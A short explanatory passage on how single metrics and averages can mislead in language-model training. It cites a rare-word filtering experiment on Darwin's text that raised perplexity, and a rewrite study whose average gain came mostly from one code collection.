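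Relying on one measure, such as vocabulary, can also lead a developer to prefer a worse model. Le trained a simple word-prediction model on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* for twelve rounds and filtered its output in different ways. Keeping the sentences with the most rare words preserved 56% of the rare vocabulary, compared with 20% for keeping a random half. But perplexity on Darwin's real text grew 12.3-fold, compared with 7.7-fold for the random half, because the filter also kept the errors around those rare words.

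Averages can also hide differences between kinds of text. In Roberts and colleagues' largest experiment, using 32% rewrites lowered the average prediction error across 16 collections of real text from 1.061 to 0.983 bits per byte. A third of that improvement came from one collection of computer code, and the error rose slightly on two collections of ordinary web pages.
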